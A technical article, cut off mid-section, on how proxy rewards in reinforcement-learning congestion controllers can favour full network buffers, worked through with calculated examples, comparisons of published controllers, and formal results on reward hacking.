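# Proxy Rewards in Learned Congestion Control: Throughput, Queuing Delay and RTT Penalties

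## What a sender controls, and what its reward stands for

Congestion control is the part of a computer's networking software that decides how fast to send data. Computers that share a link usually have no scheduler to divide it among them, so each picks its own rate. When the rates add up to more than the link can carry, the excess data waits in a queue or is lost. Engineers have hand-written rules for choosing a rate since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The designer wants a busy link on which packets spend little time waiting. Training raises the reward, but depending on how the designer has defined it, the reward can be high even when packets wait a long time.

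### Packets, windows and queues

A sender splits its data into packets, often of about 1,500 bytes each. The receiver replies to each packet with a short acknowledgement, or ACK. The time from sending a packet to receiving its ACK is the round-trip time, or RTT. TCP, the Internet's most common transport protocol, limits a sender with a congestion window, which is the maximum amount of unacknowledged data it can have in transit. With a window of 100 packets, the sender transmits 100 packets and then waits, sending one more for each ACK that returns.

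A path usually crosses several links, and the slowest is the bottleneck. When packets arrive faster than the bottleneck can forward them, they wait in a buffer, the memory in front of the link. When the buffer is full, the router drops any new packets that arrive, which is how congestion usually causes packet loss. Gettys and Nichols (2012), in *Bufferbloat*, split the time a packet spends in the network into transmission, processing and queuing. A sender can do little about transmission and processing, which together make up the base RTT, the round-trip time when every queue on the path is empty. Any time beyond that is queuing delay.

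The example link forwards 2,000 packets per second (24 megabits per second with 1,500-byte packets), has a base RTT of 50 ms and a buffer that holds 400 packets, and carries a single sender. Throughput is the number of packets acknowledged per second. In a steady state, the number of packets in flight equals throughput times RTT (Little's result). Throughput cannot exceed 2,000 packets per second, and RTT cannot fall below 0.05 seconds. Their product is 100 packets, the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), which is the smallest window that keeps the link constantly busy. With a smaller window, RTT stays at 50 ms and throughput is the window divided by 0.05 seconds. With a larger one, throughput stays at 2,000 packets per second and RTT is the window divided by that rate.

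| Window (packets) | Throughput (packets/s) | RTT (ms) | Packets in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 150 | 200 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 250 | 400 |

Increasing the number of packets in flight from 50 to 100 doubles the throughput without adding delay. Any packets beyond 100 wait in the queue, where each one delays those behind it by half a millisecond. At 500 the buffer is full, and one more packet in flight causes a loss.

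The queue at a window of 300 never drains, even though the sender is no longer sending too fast. *Controlling Queue Delay* (Nichols and Jacobson, 2012) explains why with a smaller example, in which the path needs 20 packets in flight to fill it and the sender has a window of 25. The first 25 packets leave back to back and pile up at the bottleneck, which lets them out one at a time. The ACKs come back with the same spacing, and since each ACK releases one packet, new packets arrive at the bottleneck exactly as fast as old ones leave. Five packets therefore stay in the queue for as long as the transfer lasts. The length of this standing queue depends on how far the window exceeds the BDP.

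Nichols and Jacobson distinguish a queue that absorbs a burst and clears within about one RTT from a standing queue, which persists for several. Buffers exist to hold bursts, and eliminating the burst queue would leave the link idle between them. Only the standing queue adds delay without any benefit.

### Bufferbloat

Bufferbloat is delay caused by oversized, persistently full buffers. Jim Gettys ran into it at home, where his family kept complaining that the Internet was slow. While he copied 20 gigabytes from his house to MIT, the RTT rose from its normal level of under 10 ms to about 1.2 seconds. His throughput held steady at 2 megabits per second, all the bandwidth he expected to get. When he paused the copy to read his email or look for the fault, the delay vanished almost at once.

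Buffers got this large for reasons that made sense at the time. Gettys and Nichols recount that the early Internet had too little buffering, so bursts of packets overflowed the buffers and caused heavy losses. In 1986 a large part of the network clogged up with retransmissions. The advice that followed was to give each link one BDP of buffer, assuming a 100 ms RTT. Then memory became cheap, and manufacturers began to size a single buffer for the fastest link a device might serve. When Gettys and Nichols wrote, Wi-Fi drivers commonly had room for 256 packets, and a full buffer of that size takes more than three seconds to empty at 1 megabit per second.

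Filling a buffer often harms someone other than the person who filled it. On the example link, a sender with a window of 300 keeps 200 packets in the queue. If someone else's phone call crosses the same queue, each of its packets waits 100 ms behind them.

### The best operating point, and power as a score

On the example link, a window of one BDP gives both the highest throughput and the lowest delay available, so there is no trade-off between them. This is Leonard Kleinrock's rule to "keep the pipe just full, but no fuller," from the theory he worked out in the late 1970s.

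To score the other windows, one has to decide how much delay a given amount of throughput is worth. One such score is power, which in its simplest form is throughput divided by delay. Kleinrock (2018), in *Internet Congestion Control Using the Power Metric*, credits this ratio to Giessler and colleagues. Kleinrock's own version normalises both parts, dividing the fraction of the link's capacity in use by the ratio of the actual response time to the response time on an empty network. Its maximum is 1. On the example link, with RTT as the response time, a window of 100 packets scores 1, 50 scores 0.5, 300 scores 0.33 and 500 scores 0.2.

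Power sets one fixed tradeoff between throughput and delay, in which halving the throughput is exactly as bad as doubling the RTT. Half the throughput with no queuing delay therefore scores higher than full throughput at triple the RTT. Someone on a phone call would agree with that ranking, but someone downloading a large file would not.

The sharp corner at 100 packets also depends on traffic arriving smoothly. Kleinrock analyses packets that arrive at random and take random times to serve. In the standard single-queue model (M/M/1), power peaks when the link is only half busy and the response time is twice its minimum, because the link needs spare capacity to absorb bursts. The average number of packets in the system at that peak is still one, which is that model's BDP. The best number in flight is also equal or close to the BDP in several other models, so the advice to keep one BDP in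 flight applies more widely than the advice to run the link at 100%. His analysis covers steady states, but not how a sender should find the right point while conditions change.

Power is still used, both as the optimisation goal for networks with many flows and routes (Tsai and Kleinrock, 2025) and in the reward of the learned controller Orca.

### Loss-based and delay-based senders

Hand-written controllers differ mainly in the signal that makes them slow down. A loss-based sender, such as TCP CUBIC, keeps raising its window until packets are lost. *RFC 9438* (Xu, Ha and colleagues, 2023), which standardises CUBIC, says it is the default in the Linux, Windows and Apple systems. After a loss, CUBIC cuts its window to 0.7 of its size and starts growing it again. It responds similarly to explicit congestion marks, which some routers send. Alone on the example link, and with no such marks,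 CUBIC would raise its window to about 500 packets, lose one, and cut the window to about 350. That would still leave 250 packets in the queue, so the queue would never empty and RTT would swing between roughly 175 and 250 ms. A delay-based sender takes a rise in RTT as a sign that a queue is forming and slows down before the buffer overflows. Some designs fit neither category. BBR, as currently specified in *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), builds a model of the path from measurements of delivery rate, RTT and loss, and uses it to set both its sending rate and its limit on data in flight.

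### Congestion control as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with a policy, a function (now usually a neural network) from what the program has observed to what it does next. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) formulated congestion control as a reinforcement learning problem and used that formulation to build a controller called Aurora. They were motivated partly by the fact that CUBIC slows down after any loss, even one unrelated to congestion, such as a loss that occurs when a phone moves between base stations. A program trained on many links might learn to distinguish congestion losses from other losses.

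Aurora divides time into monitor intervals. It sets a sending rate at the start of each one, holds it to the end, and gathers the ACKs that report the result. Its action is a number that raises or lowers the rate by a small proportion. An action of +1 multiplies the rate by 1.025, and −1 divides it by the same factor. Aurora sets a rate where CUBIC sets a window, but the queue length is calculated the same way for both. If Aurora sends at exactly 2,000 packets per second, the queue on the example link stays the same length. An action of +1 raises the rate to 2,050, so the queue grows by 50 packets every second and an empty buffer fills in eight seconds.

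The observation is a short history of three statistics computed from ACKs. The latency gradient measures how quickly RTT is changing, the latency ratio divides the current interval's average RTT by the lowest such average so far, and the sending ratio divides packets sent by packets acknowledged. Ratios suit the task because they mean roughly the same on a fast link as on a slow one. Suppose the sender builds up a queue of 200 packets on the example link, then returns to 2,000 packets per second. The gradient is 0 because RTT is steady, and the sending ratio is 1 because every packet gets through. Only the latency ratio, which is 150 ms divided by 50 ms, or 3, suggests a standing queue, and only if the sender has measured the path while the queue was empty.

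After each interval the program receives its reward. Aurora's is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as the fraction of packets that never earned an ACK. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 a reward ten intervals away keeps about 90% of its weight, with γ at 0.5 it keeps a tenth of one per cent, and with γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts.

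The discount factor γ matters because the consequences of an action come late. On the example link, the first ACK for a packet sent at a new rate takes 50 ms to return when the queue is empty and 250 ms when the buffer is full, and a slightly excessive rate may take seconds to build a queue. When Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with all three values of γ, it never learned a useful policy at 0, eventually learned a reasonable one at 0.5, and learned fastest at 0.99.

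Learned controllers are still research systems. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) compares three of them (Orca, Sage and Astraea) with CUBIC, the third version of BBR and an older rate-learning scheme, using 404 hours of experiments on emulated networks. The learned senders could fill the available bandwidth while mostly keeping latency low, and they coped with losses unrelated to congestion. They did worse when bandwidth and delay changed during a transfer. The comparison leaves out Aurora, which the same group had earlier found to perform poorly in realistic settings, especially when several flows compete. Jay and colleagues had reported that Aurora used the link almost fully with latency far below CUBIC's, but those results came from tests with one sender on one link.

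### The true objective and the proxy

The true objective is what the designer wants, which here is a busy link with little queuing delay for everyone using it. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises instead. Some proxy is unavoidable because a sender on a real network learns about the network only from its own ACKs. Jay and colleagues point out that a sender typically has no explicit information about the link's bandwidth, the buffer size, the router's queuing policy, or how many other connections share the link and what rules they follow.

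A sender cannot always tell from ACKs alone whether its packets are waiting in a queue. Suppose it has a window of 300 packets and measures 2,000 ACKs per second and an RTT of 150 ms. It may be on the example link with 200 packets in the queue, or on a longer path with a base RTT of 150 ms and no queue. Cutting the window to 100 packets would not reduce throughput in the first case but would reduce it by two thirds in the second. The sender has even less information about other users' delay. The ACKs for a phone call stuck behind those 200 packets go to a different sender, and the first sender's RTT reflects the caller's delay only because both flows wait in the same queue.

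Designers therefore build rewards from what the sender can measure. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, a 2026 study of how such controllers fail, describes the reward of Sage as a combination of throughput, latency and packet loss. *Transformer-Based Multipath Congestion Control* (2026), on a controller for phones that send over several wireless links at once, uses latency to indicate queue depth. *CCLab* (2026), a system that searches for network conditions in which controllers perform badly, defines queuing delay as the smoothed RTT minus the minimum RTT the sender has observed. That minimum is an estimate of the base RTT and is sometimes inaccurate.

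A simulator contains the true queue length, so a designer who trains in one could put it directly into the reward. Aurora was trained in a simulator, but its reward uses only throughput, latency and loss. These have the advantage that a sender can also compute them on a real path, where it isn't given the queue length.

Even with perfect measurements, a designer must decide how much weight to give delay. Jay and colleagues note that online games may need very low latency, while bandwidth matters far more for large file transfers. In one of its tests, *CCLab* makes utilisation the main target and queuing delay only a constraint, arguing that most TCP applications are not sensitive to latency and that RTT is usually much larger than queuing delay. The first reason is fair for bulk transfers that have a link to themselves, but the second fails wherever buffers are large. A full buffer on the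 example link adds 200 ms to a base RTT of 50 ms, and the queue accounted for nearly all of the 1.2 seconds on Gettys's home connection. If a designer drops delay from the reward for the second reason, windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets get the same score.

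## How a reward for acknowledged bytes fills the queue

Several things push training towards a longer queue, even when windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets all earn the same reward. Some come from the network and others from how the designer computes the reward from ACKs, so a designer who fixes one can still run into another. All figures for the example link and its variants are calculated, not measured.

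### Equal scores above one BDP

Suppose the reward is the number of packets acknowledged per second. An agent with a window of 300 that tries 290 or 310 gets a reward of 2,000 each time, so it has no reason to grow or shrink the window. It may keep whatever window its early random exploration reached.

The same tie exists for a sender that sets a rate. *PCC Vivace* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2018) describes a lone sender that tries two rates, both faster than the link, while the buffer still has room. The two rates give the same goodput (useful data delivered per second) and the same loss rate, and differ only in how quickly delay grows.

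*MARLIN* (Galliera, Morelli and colleagues, 2023) trained a controller with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that maximises the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. When several actions look equally good, the bonus favours choosing each with equal probability. A sender that chose evenly among all windows from 100 to 500 would have an average window of 300, and its packets would wait 100 ms on average. MARLIN's agent chooses a percentage change to the window rather than the window itself, so it wouldn't produce exactly this spread, but a throughput reward wouldn't push it back towards 100.

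Errors in setting the window also break ties in favor of larger windows. Suppose the window lands 20 packets above or below its target, with equal chance. A sender that aims for 100 gets 80 half the time, which yields only 1,600 packets per second, so it averages 1,800. A sender that aims for 120 gets either 100 or 140 and averages 2,000. Because throughput falls only when the window is too small, the best response to any uncertainty is to aim high.

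Training on many links has a similar effect. Suppose half the paths have a BDP of 100 packets, half have a BDP of 200, and the policy can't tell them apart. A window of 200 packets gets full throughput on all of them, but leaves a standing queue of 100 packets on the paths with the smaller BDP.

### Why a loss penalty comes too late

Many rewards also subtract a penalty for lost packets. On the example link, this penalty makes no difference for windows between 100 and 500 packets, because the router drops nothing until the buffer is full. The penalty only rules out windows above 500 packets, and the queuing delay has already reached 200 ms at that size.

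The delay that the penalty allows therefore depends on the size of the buffer, which the sender doesn't know. Doubling the buffer to 800 packets raises the largest window without loss to 900 packets and the queuing delay at that window to 400 ms.

Large buffers also make the penalty less effective at preventing loss. Dong and colleagues tested two senders that responded to loss but not to delay, with buffers of different sizes. As the buffer grew, loss fell at first because the buffer could absorb more of the randomness in packet arrivals. Loss then rose again because the senders filled the larger buffer, which lengthened the RTT and made them slower to react when it overflowed.

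Designers have a good reason to keep the loss penalty small, since not every loss comes from congestion. Dong and colleagues set theirs so that a sender would tolerate up to 5% random loss. But they also proved that as more such senders share a link, the congestion loss they cause one another approaches the same 5%.

### The queue as a reserve

So far the extra packets have been useless. On a link whose speed changes, some of them do raise throughput.

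Suppose a link has the same 50 ms base RTT, but its capacity alternates each second between 1,000 and 3,000 packets per second. Its BDP is then 50 packets in the slow phase and 150 in the fast phase. The buffer is large enough never to overflow. Apart from brief transitions, a sender with a fixed window gets the following results.

| Window (packets) | Throughput, slow phase (packets/s) | Queuing delay, slow phase (ms) | Throughput, fast phase (packets/s) | Average throughput (packets/s) |
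|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The window must be at least 150 packets to achieve full throughput. A 150-packet window puts 100 packets in the queue during every slow phase, so each packet waits there for 100 ms.

Those 100 queued packets keep the link fully used when it speeds up. For the next 50 ms, the sender receives ACKs for packets that crossed the bottleneck before the change, so new packets keep arriving at the slow rate. The link could forward 150 packets in that time, but only 50 arrive. The other 100 come from the queue, which empties just as ACKs start to return at the faster rate.

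A queue also lets the sender detect when the link speeds up. With a window of 50 and no packets waiting, the sender gets 1,000 ACKs per second and an RTT of 50 ms both before and after the change, so it can't detect it. With packets waiting, the ACKs speed up as soon as the link does. *Optimal Congestion Control for Time-Varying Wireless Links* (Goyal, Alizadeh and Anderson, 2022) makes this point about delay and loss in general. When a link has spare capacity, these signals reveal little about how much, so the sender has to increase its rate blindly.

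Suppose the router reported its speed, and the sender could switch between windows of 50 and 150 packets one base RTT after each change. At each speed-up, it would deliver 100 fewer packets than the link could carry, a loss of 2.5% of the 4,000 packets in each two-second cycle. At each slow-down, 100 packets would still queue, but if the sender paused, the queue would clear about 150 ms after the change instead of lasting the whole second. A reward that counts only throughput favours the fixed window of 150 because its reserve avoids that 2.5% loss.

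Goyal and colleagues proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. In their basic model, time passes in rounds of one base RTT, and the link's capacity in each round is its previous capacity multiplied by a random factor. The sender chooses its rate before it knows the factor. They derived a curve that gives, for any queuing delay, the smallest share of capacity a sender can leave unused on average. The more the factor varies, the more capacity the sender must leave unused for the same delay.

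A simplified case shows where the limit comes from. In each round, the capacity is equally likely to halve or double, and the base RTT is 50 ms.

- To keep the link busy in every round, the sender must supply enough data for a doubling. If the capacity halves instead, the link has four times what it can forward in that round, and the leftover takes three more rounds, or 150 ms, to clear. The average queuing delay is therefore at least 75 ms.
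- To avoid any queue, the sender can supply only enough for a halving. If the capacity doubles, three quarters of it goes unused, so the average waste is at least 37.5%.

The bound holds even when the sender receives the exact capacity and queue length of the previous round from the router, so a sender that has to infer them from ACKs can do no better, however well it is trained. In the best control law that Goyal and colleagues found for this model, the designer has to choose a constant that sets the trade-off between idle capacity and queue length. Leaving delay out of the reward amounts to choosing the setting with no idle capacity and the longest queue.

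Real links also vary, though not exactly as in the model. Goyal and colleagues note that a phone's available bandwidth can change by a factor of two within a few seconds as the user moves or turns. *Cellular Controlled Delay TCP (C2TCP)* (2018) tests CUBIC on a recorded cellular link with a deep buffer for each user, and finds that delay is especially high when capacity drops suddenly after a period of high capacity. Such a drop corresponds to the start of the slow phase in the alternating example.

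### Steps that last one round trip

A designer also has to decide how long each of the agent's steps lasts. One RTT is a natural choice, because a sender can't observe the effect of a new window any sooner. MARLIN, for instance, waits at least one smoothed RTT (a running average of recent measurements) between actions. But the RTT grows with the queue, so the sender's behaviour changes the length of the step.

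Suppose the reward is the number of packets acknowledged during the step. In one RTT the receiver acknowledges one window's worth of packets, so the reward equals the window. On the example link, a window of 100 gives a reward of 100 per step and a window of 500 gives 500. Both windows deliver 2,000 packets per second, but the larger window's steps last five times as long (250 ms against 50 ms). The two windows therefore no longer tie, because the agent gets five times the reward per step for filling the buffer.

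Per-step discounting doesn't correct this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward sums to 100 times its per-step value, so the two windows have returns of 10,000 and 50,000.

The obvious fix is to divide the reward by elapsed time, which gives 2,000 packets per second for both windows. Whether a reward favours long queues also depends on how the designer ends an episode, the period over which training adds up rewards. The table gives undiscounted totals for an episode with a fixed length of 200 steps and for one with a fixed length of 10 seconds.

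| Reward per step | 200 steps, window 100 | 200 steps, window 500 | 10 seconds, window 100 | 10 seconds, window 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets acknowledged | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Packets acknowledged, divided by elapsed time | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| −0.5 on a fully used link | −100 | −100 | −100 | −20 |

With a window of 500, 200 steps take 50 seconds, so only 40 steps fit in 10 seconds. The raw packet count is misleading over a fixed number of steps but fair over a fixed time. The repaired reward is fair over a fixed number of steps. Over a fixed time, it unintentionally favours a short queue, because a shorter RTT allows more steps and each step adds to the total.

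Negative rewards reverse that accidental effect. If every step gives a reward of −0.5, the sender with the full buffer takes fewer steps in 10 seconds and ends with −20 instead of −100. A longer RTT now earns a higher total reward, though throughput is the same and the designer may have intended the negative reward to encourage speed. The same happens if the episode ends when a fixed-size file has arrived, because 20,000 packets take 200 steps with the small window and 40 with the large one.

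Galliera and colleagues used strictly negative rewards to penalize every step spent on a transfer. Their basic reward compares the data acknowledged since the start of the episode with the amount that would have filled the link, and is −0.5 per step when the two are equal. They avoided making the total reward depend on the RTT by ending episodes after 200 steps rather than after a fixed time, so perfect use of the link totals −100 at any RTT.

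They also used bootstrapping. When training cuts an episode off, the algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so the agent learns as if the transfer never ended. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.5 per step totals −50 for any window, which removes the advantage of long steps even if the cut-off comes after a fixed time. Bootstrapping does not correct a reward that counts raw packets, which still favours the window of 500 by five to one.

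Another solution is to stop the queue from changing the length of a step. *MVFST-RL* (Sivakumar, Delalleau and colleagues, 2019) uses fixed steps of 100 ms. *MACC* (2022) also acts at a fixed interval, and its reward counts the segments acknowledged, then subtracts the bytes in flight and the window. In *RayNet* (2023), a simulation platform for training network protocols, each step lasts twice the lowest RTT the sender has observed in the past 10 seconds. On the example link, a step lasts 100 ms if the sender has measured an RTT with the queue empty during that time. If the sender keeps a window of 500 for more than 10 seconds, the lowest recent RTT becomes 250 ms and the step lengthens to 500 ms, so a raw packet count would again grow with the queue.

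### Counting the wrong bytes

A reward can also go wrong by counting something other than useful delivery, most simply by counting data as the sender transmits it. On the example link, a sender transmitting 3,000 packets per second would get 50% more reward than one transmitting 2,000, although the link delivers 2,000 either way. The excess fills the buffer in 0.4 seconds, and the router drops no packets until then. Vivace's score also rises with the sending rate, but it relies on separate loss and delay terms to discourage excessive rates.

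Counting ACKs is better but can still overstate delivery. When an ACK takes too long, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. If the packet was only waiting in a long queue, both copies arrive, and in a protocol that acknowledges every packet received, both are acknowledged. If one in ten acknowledged packets is a second copy, the reward remains at 2,000 while useful delivery falls to 1,800. A long queue makes these unnecessary retransmissions more likely, so the count becomes less accurate as delay grows. The remedy is to keep separate records of bytes sent, acknowledged, retransmitted and lost, as Sivakumar and colleagues did, and to count each piece of data once.

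*When Machine Learning Meets Congestion Control* (2020), a survey with its own simulations, notes that a receiver distorts measurements of throughput and RTT when it delays its ACKs. Some links also release ACKs in bunches. On the example link, a sender should receive 20 ACKs every 10 ms. If 40 arrive in one interval and none in the next, the sender measures 4,000 packets per second and then zero.

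The average of those two readings is correct, so bunching doesn't always favour a longer queue. But the true throughput is the same for all windows between 100 and 500 packets, so any measured difference between them is noise. An agent that is trying a large window when a burst arrives may learn that large windows are better.

Bunching can also have the opposite effect and favour a shorter queue. *Multi-Objective Congestion Control* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2021) presents MOCC, a controller designed to serve several kinds of application. MOCC's reward divides throughput by link capacity. Outside the simulator, MOCC estimates that capacity as the highest throughput measured so far. After one false reading of 4,000, double the true capacity, a full link would score 0.5 instead of 1. Throughput would then count for half as much relative to delay.

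Sivakumar and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over the last ten ACK packets and stretching the averaging period to at least 100 ms. If ACKs stop arriving for longer than that period, the throughput estimate falls steadily to zero.

### Vivace with and without its latency term

The closest controlled test of these ideas, from 2018, used Vivace, which learns during the transfer instead of using a trained neural network. Vivace tries one rate 5% above its current rate and another 5% below, computes a score (its utility) for each, and moves towards the higher score. Dong and colleagues tested two versions. Vivace-Latency uses the full utility, which includes a penalty for rising RTT. Vivace-Loss is otherwise identical but sets the weight of that penalty to zero, so its utility depends only on the sending rate and a penalty for loss.

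Vivace-Loss and Vivace-Latency were tested on an emulated link with a capacity of 100 megabits per second, a base RTT of 30 ms and a range of buffer sizes. With Vivace-Loss, the 95th percentile of the delay added by the sender was around 100% of the delay of a completely full buffer. The same was true of CUBIC and of Allegro, Vivace's predecessor, whose standard utility also leaves out delay. Vivace-Latency always added less than 2 ms.

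One of the buffers held 750 kilobytes, twice the BDP. When full, it takes 60 ms to empty at 100 megabits per second, so 100% means an RTT of about 90 ms instead of 30. Vivace kept delay low with little loss of throughput on this link. Dong and colleagues report that it exceeded 90 megabits per second with a buffer of 7.5 kilobytes. TCP Vegas, an older delay-based sender, also kept delay low, but only by leaving some of the bandwidth unused.

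This is good evidence that the missing latency term caused the extra delay, because nothing else about the sender changed. It is less clear how. Vivace-Loss's utility rises with its sending rate, so it was rewarded for exceeding the link's capacity until the buffer overflowed. A sender rewarded only for delivered data would have earned the same reward for sending at capacity or above it.

The 95th percentile is also limited because it would be close to the maximum even if the buffer were full only a tenth of the time. CUBIC, for example, scores around 100% although its queue shrinks after every loss. The result therefore shows that Vivace-Loss regularly filled the buffer, but not that it kept the buffer full.

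The same two versions gave a different result when Dong and colleagues replayed a recording of a Verizon LTE connection, on which capacity changes sharply within milliseconds. Vivace-Latency had the lowest throughput of all the senders they tried, which they attribute to noisy latency measurements. Vivace-Loss, which has no latency term, had about half the delay of BBR with 16% less throughput, and about 95% less delay than CUBIC with 23% less throughput. It also had about 95% less delay than a version of Allegro whose utility did include latency.

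So a sender can have a fairly short queue without a latency term, and including the term doesn't rule out a very long one. Dong and colleagues attribute Allegro's trouble to overly aggressive behaviour. A rule outside the utility may partly explain Vivace-Loss's lower delay. Vivace halves its rate if, after four RTTs, it still hasn't determined what happened to an interval's packets. This would make it slow down when delay rises suddenly, whatever the utility contains, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

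### Later comparisons

Later work on trained controllers comes close to repeating this test, but mostly without measuring the delay. In the closest match, MARLIN, Galliera and colleagues trained one agent with their basic reward and another with an added RTT penalty, because they worried that a reward for acknowledged data would favour actions that cause queuing delay. Both agents trained on a real network limited to 250 kilobytes per second, with 100 ms of added latency, 3% random loss and the same pattern of background traffic. Each then sent a 3-megabyte file 100 times.

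| Sender | Average transfer time (s) | Transfers aborted after 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MARLIN without RTT penalty | 46.1 | 4 |
| MARLIN with RTT penalty | 50.31 | 20 |
| TCP CUBIC | 45.03 | none reported |

The averages for MARLIN exclude aborted transfers. The agent with the penalty was slower on average and failed more often, although it made the fastest transfer, at 24.84 seconds. Galliera and colleagues don't report how much queuing delay the two agents caused, so we can see a drawback of the penalty but can't tell whether it had any benefit.

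The design also limited the delay by capping the window at 50 kilobytes, about twice the link's BDP assuming a base RTT of 100 ms. With no other traffic, a window at the cap would add around 100 ms of queuing delay. After the initial random phase, the agent never reached the cap.

Ma and colleagues' evaluation of MOCC has a similar gap. For bulk file transfers, they gave MOCC a reward with all the weight on throughput and none on latency or loss. Its transfers finished 1.56% sooner than CUBIC's on average, but they judged this test by completion time alone, so any queue MOCC built would not have counted against it.

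Ma and colleagues measured delay when they compared MOCC with two versions of Aurora, one trained for throughput and one for latency. In one test, the throughput version's latency was 1.48 times the minimum, against 1.16 for MOCC with its weights set for low latency. On the example link, a ratio of 1.48 would mean 24 ms of queuing. In another test, Aurora trained for latency used 66% of the link, while MOCC with its weights set for throughput used 89%. These differences are in the expected direction, but they don't give the reward weights for either version of Aurora, so the throughput version's reward may still have included some penalty for delay.

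In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm*, Ağlamazlar, Eken and Geçici (2025) trained a controller with two different latency weights but report no run with the weight at zero, perhaps because a delay term is now a standard part of the reward. However, in the simulations in *When Machine Learning Meets Congestion Control*, the learned controllers had longer RTTs than NewReno, an older loss-based form of TCP, even though their reward included a penalty for queuing delay. The survey attributes this to their more aggressive window increases.

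Newer experiments that remove the penalty come from other fields. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) trained a traffic-light controller with penalties for waiting time and queue length. The average delay per vehicle rose by 10.3% without the waiting penalty, by 17.5% without the queue penalty, and by 175.5% without either. The comparison with networks is loose, because the controller without either penalty had no useful signal left to learn from, whereas a congestion controller without a delay term can still learn from throughput. The results do suggest that when two penalties overlap, removing one may reveal little about how much the agent depends on the two together.

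*KISS* (2026), on devices that learn to share a wireless channel, is closer to the networking case. When its experimenters removed only the reward's penalties for idling and for growing buffers, total throughput rose to a peak of about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some devices did this by taking over the channel and starving the others. The starved devices had to wait, but their waiting did not lower the aggressive devices' own rewards.

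## Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning, applied to this case

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Low throughput usually means an idle link, so throughput is a reasonable measure of a sender as long as nobody is maximising it. But a sender trained to maximise throughput can keep 400 packets in the queue and still get a perfect score. In reinforcement learning, this kind of failure, where training raises the proxy reward and the true objective gets worse, is usually called reward hacking.

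Since about 2020, several groups have turned this idea into definitions and theorems. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and the example link is simple enough to check those conditions by hand. The check needs a true objective. Power (throughput divided by delay, with a maximum of 1) can serve as that objective, although there are other ways to weigh throughput against delay.

### When two rewards disagree

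*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower it under the true reward.

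Windows of 99 and 500 packets are such a pair. Windows of 100 and 500 packets don't qualify because they tie on throughput, and the definition counts only strict reversals.

| Window (packets) | Throughput (packets/s) | RTT (ms) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1,980 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 250 | 0.20 |

The full buffer has 1% higher throughput but only about a fifth of the power. The exact formula for power hardly matters, because the full buffer also ranks lower under any objective where cutting RTT from 250 ms to 50 ms outweighs losing 1% of throughput.

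How much a designer can safely leave out of a proxy reward depends on the choices open to the agent. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted is worth no more in total than the least valuable item the proxy counts.

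A sender that can only use windows of 10, 100, 300 or 500 passes this test. Throughput is lowest at 10 and equal at the other three windows, and power is also lowest at 10, where it is 0.1. But passing the test doesn't prevent the sender from moving from 100 to 500, which leaves throughput unchanged and cuts power from 1 to 0.2.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. But on the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Limiting that set to policies that score close to the maximum, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't remove this restriction. To see how random choices matter in congestion control, suppose a sender picks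 a window at the start of each transfer, choosing 100 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. It averages 1,820 packets per second and a power of 0.91. A sender that always uses 500 gets 2,000 packets per second and a power of 0.2, so throughput and power rank these two senders in opposite orders.

For the example link, one reversed pair is enough without the theorem. The theorem matters more for rewards that already include a correction. Aurora's reward subtracts 1,000 times the latency in seconds and scores a window of 100 highest, but it gives windows of 99 and 500 the same score (19,750) and ranks 500 above 98.

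Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. Aurora's reward gives an agent no incentive to settle at 500 when 100 scores higher. Their definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts good behaviour that the proxy undervalues as well as bad behaviour that it overvalues. The proofs assume finite sets of states and actions, whereas Aurora can change its rate by any small proportion.

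### Leaving delay out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that omit something people care about. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. The model represents limited resources with a function that rises strictly with every attribute, and the agent can reach only states where the function's value stays within a limit.

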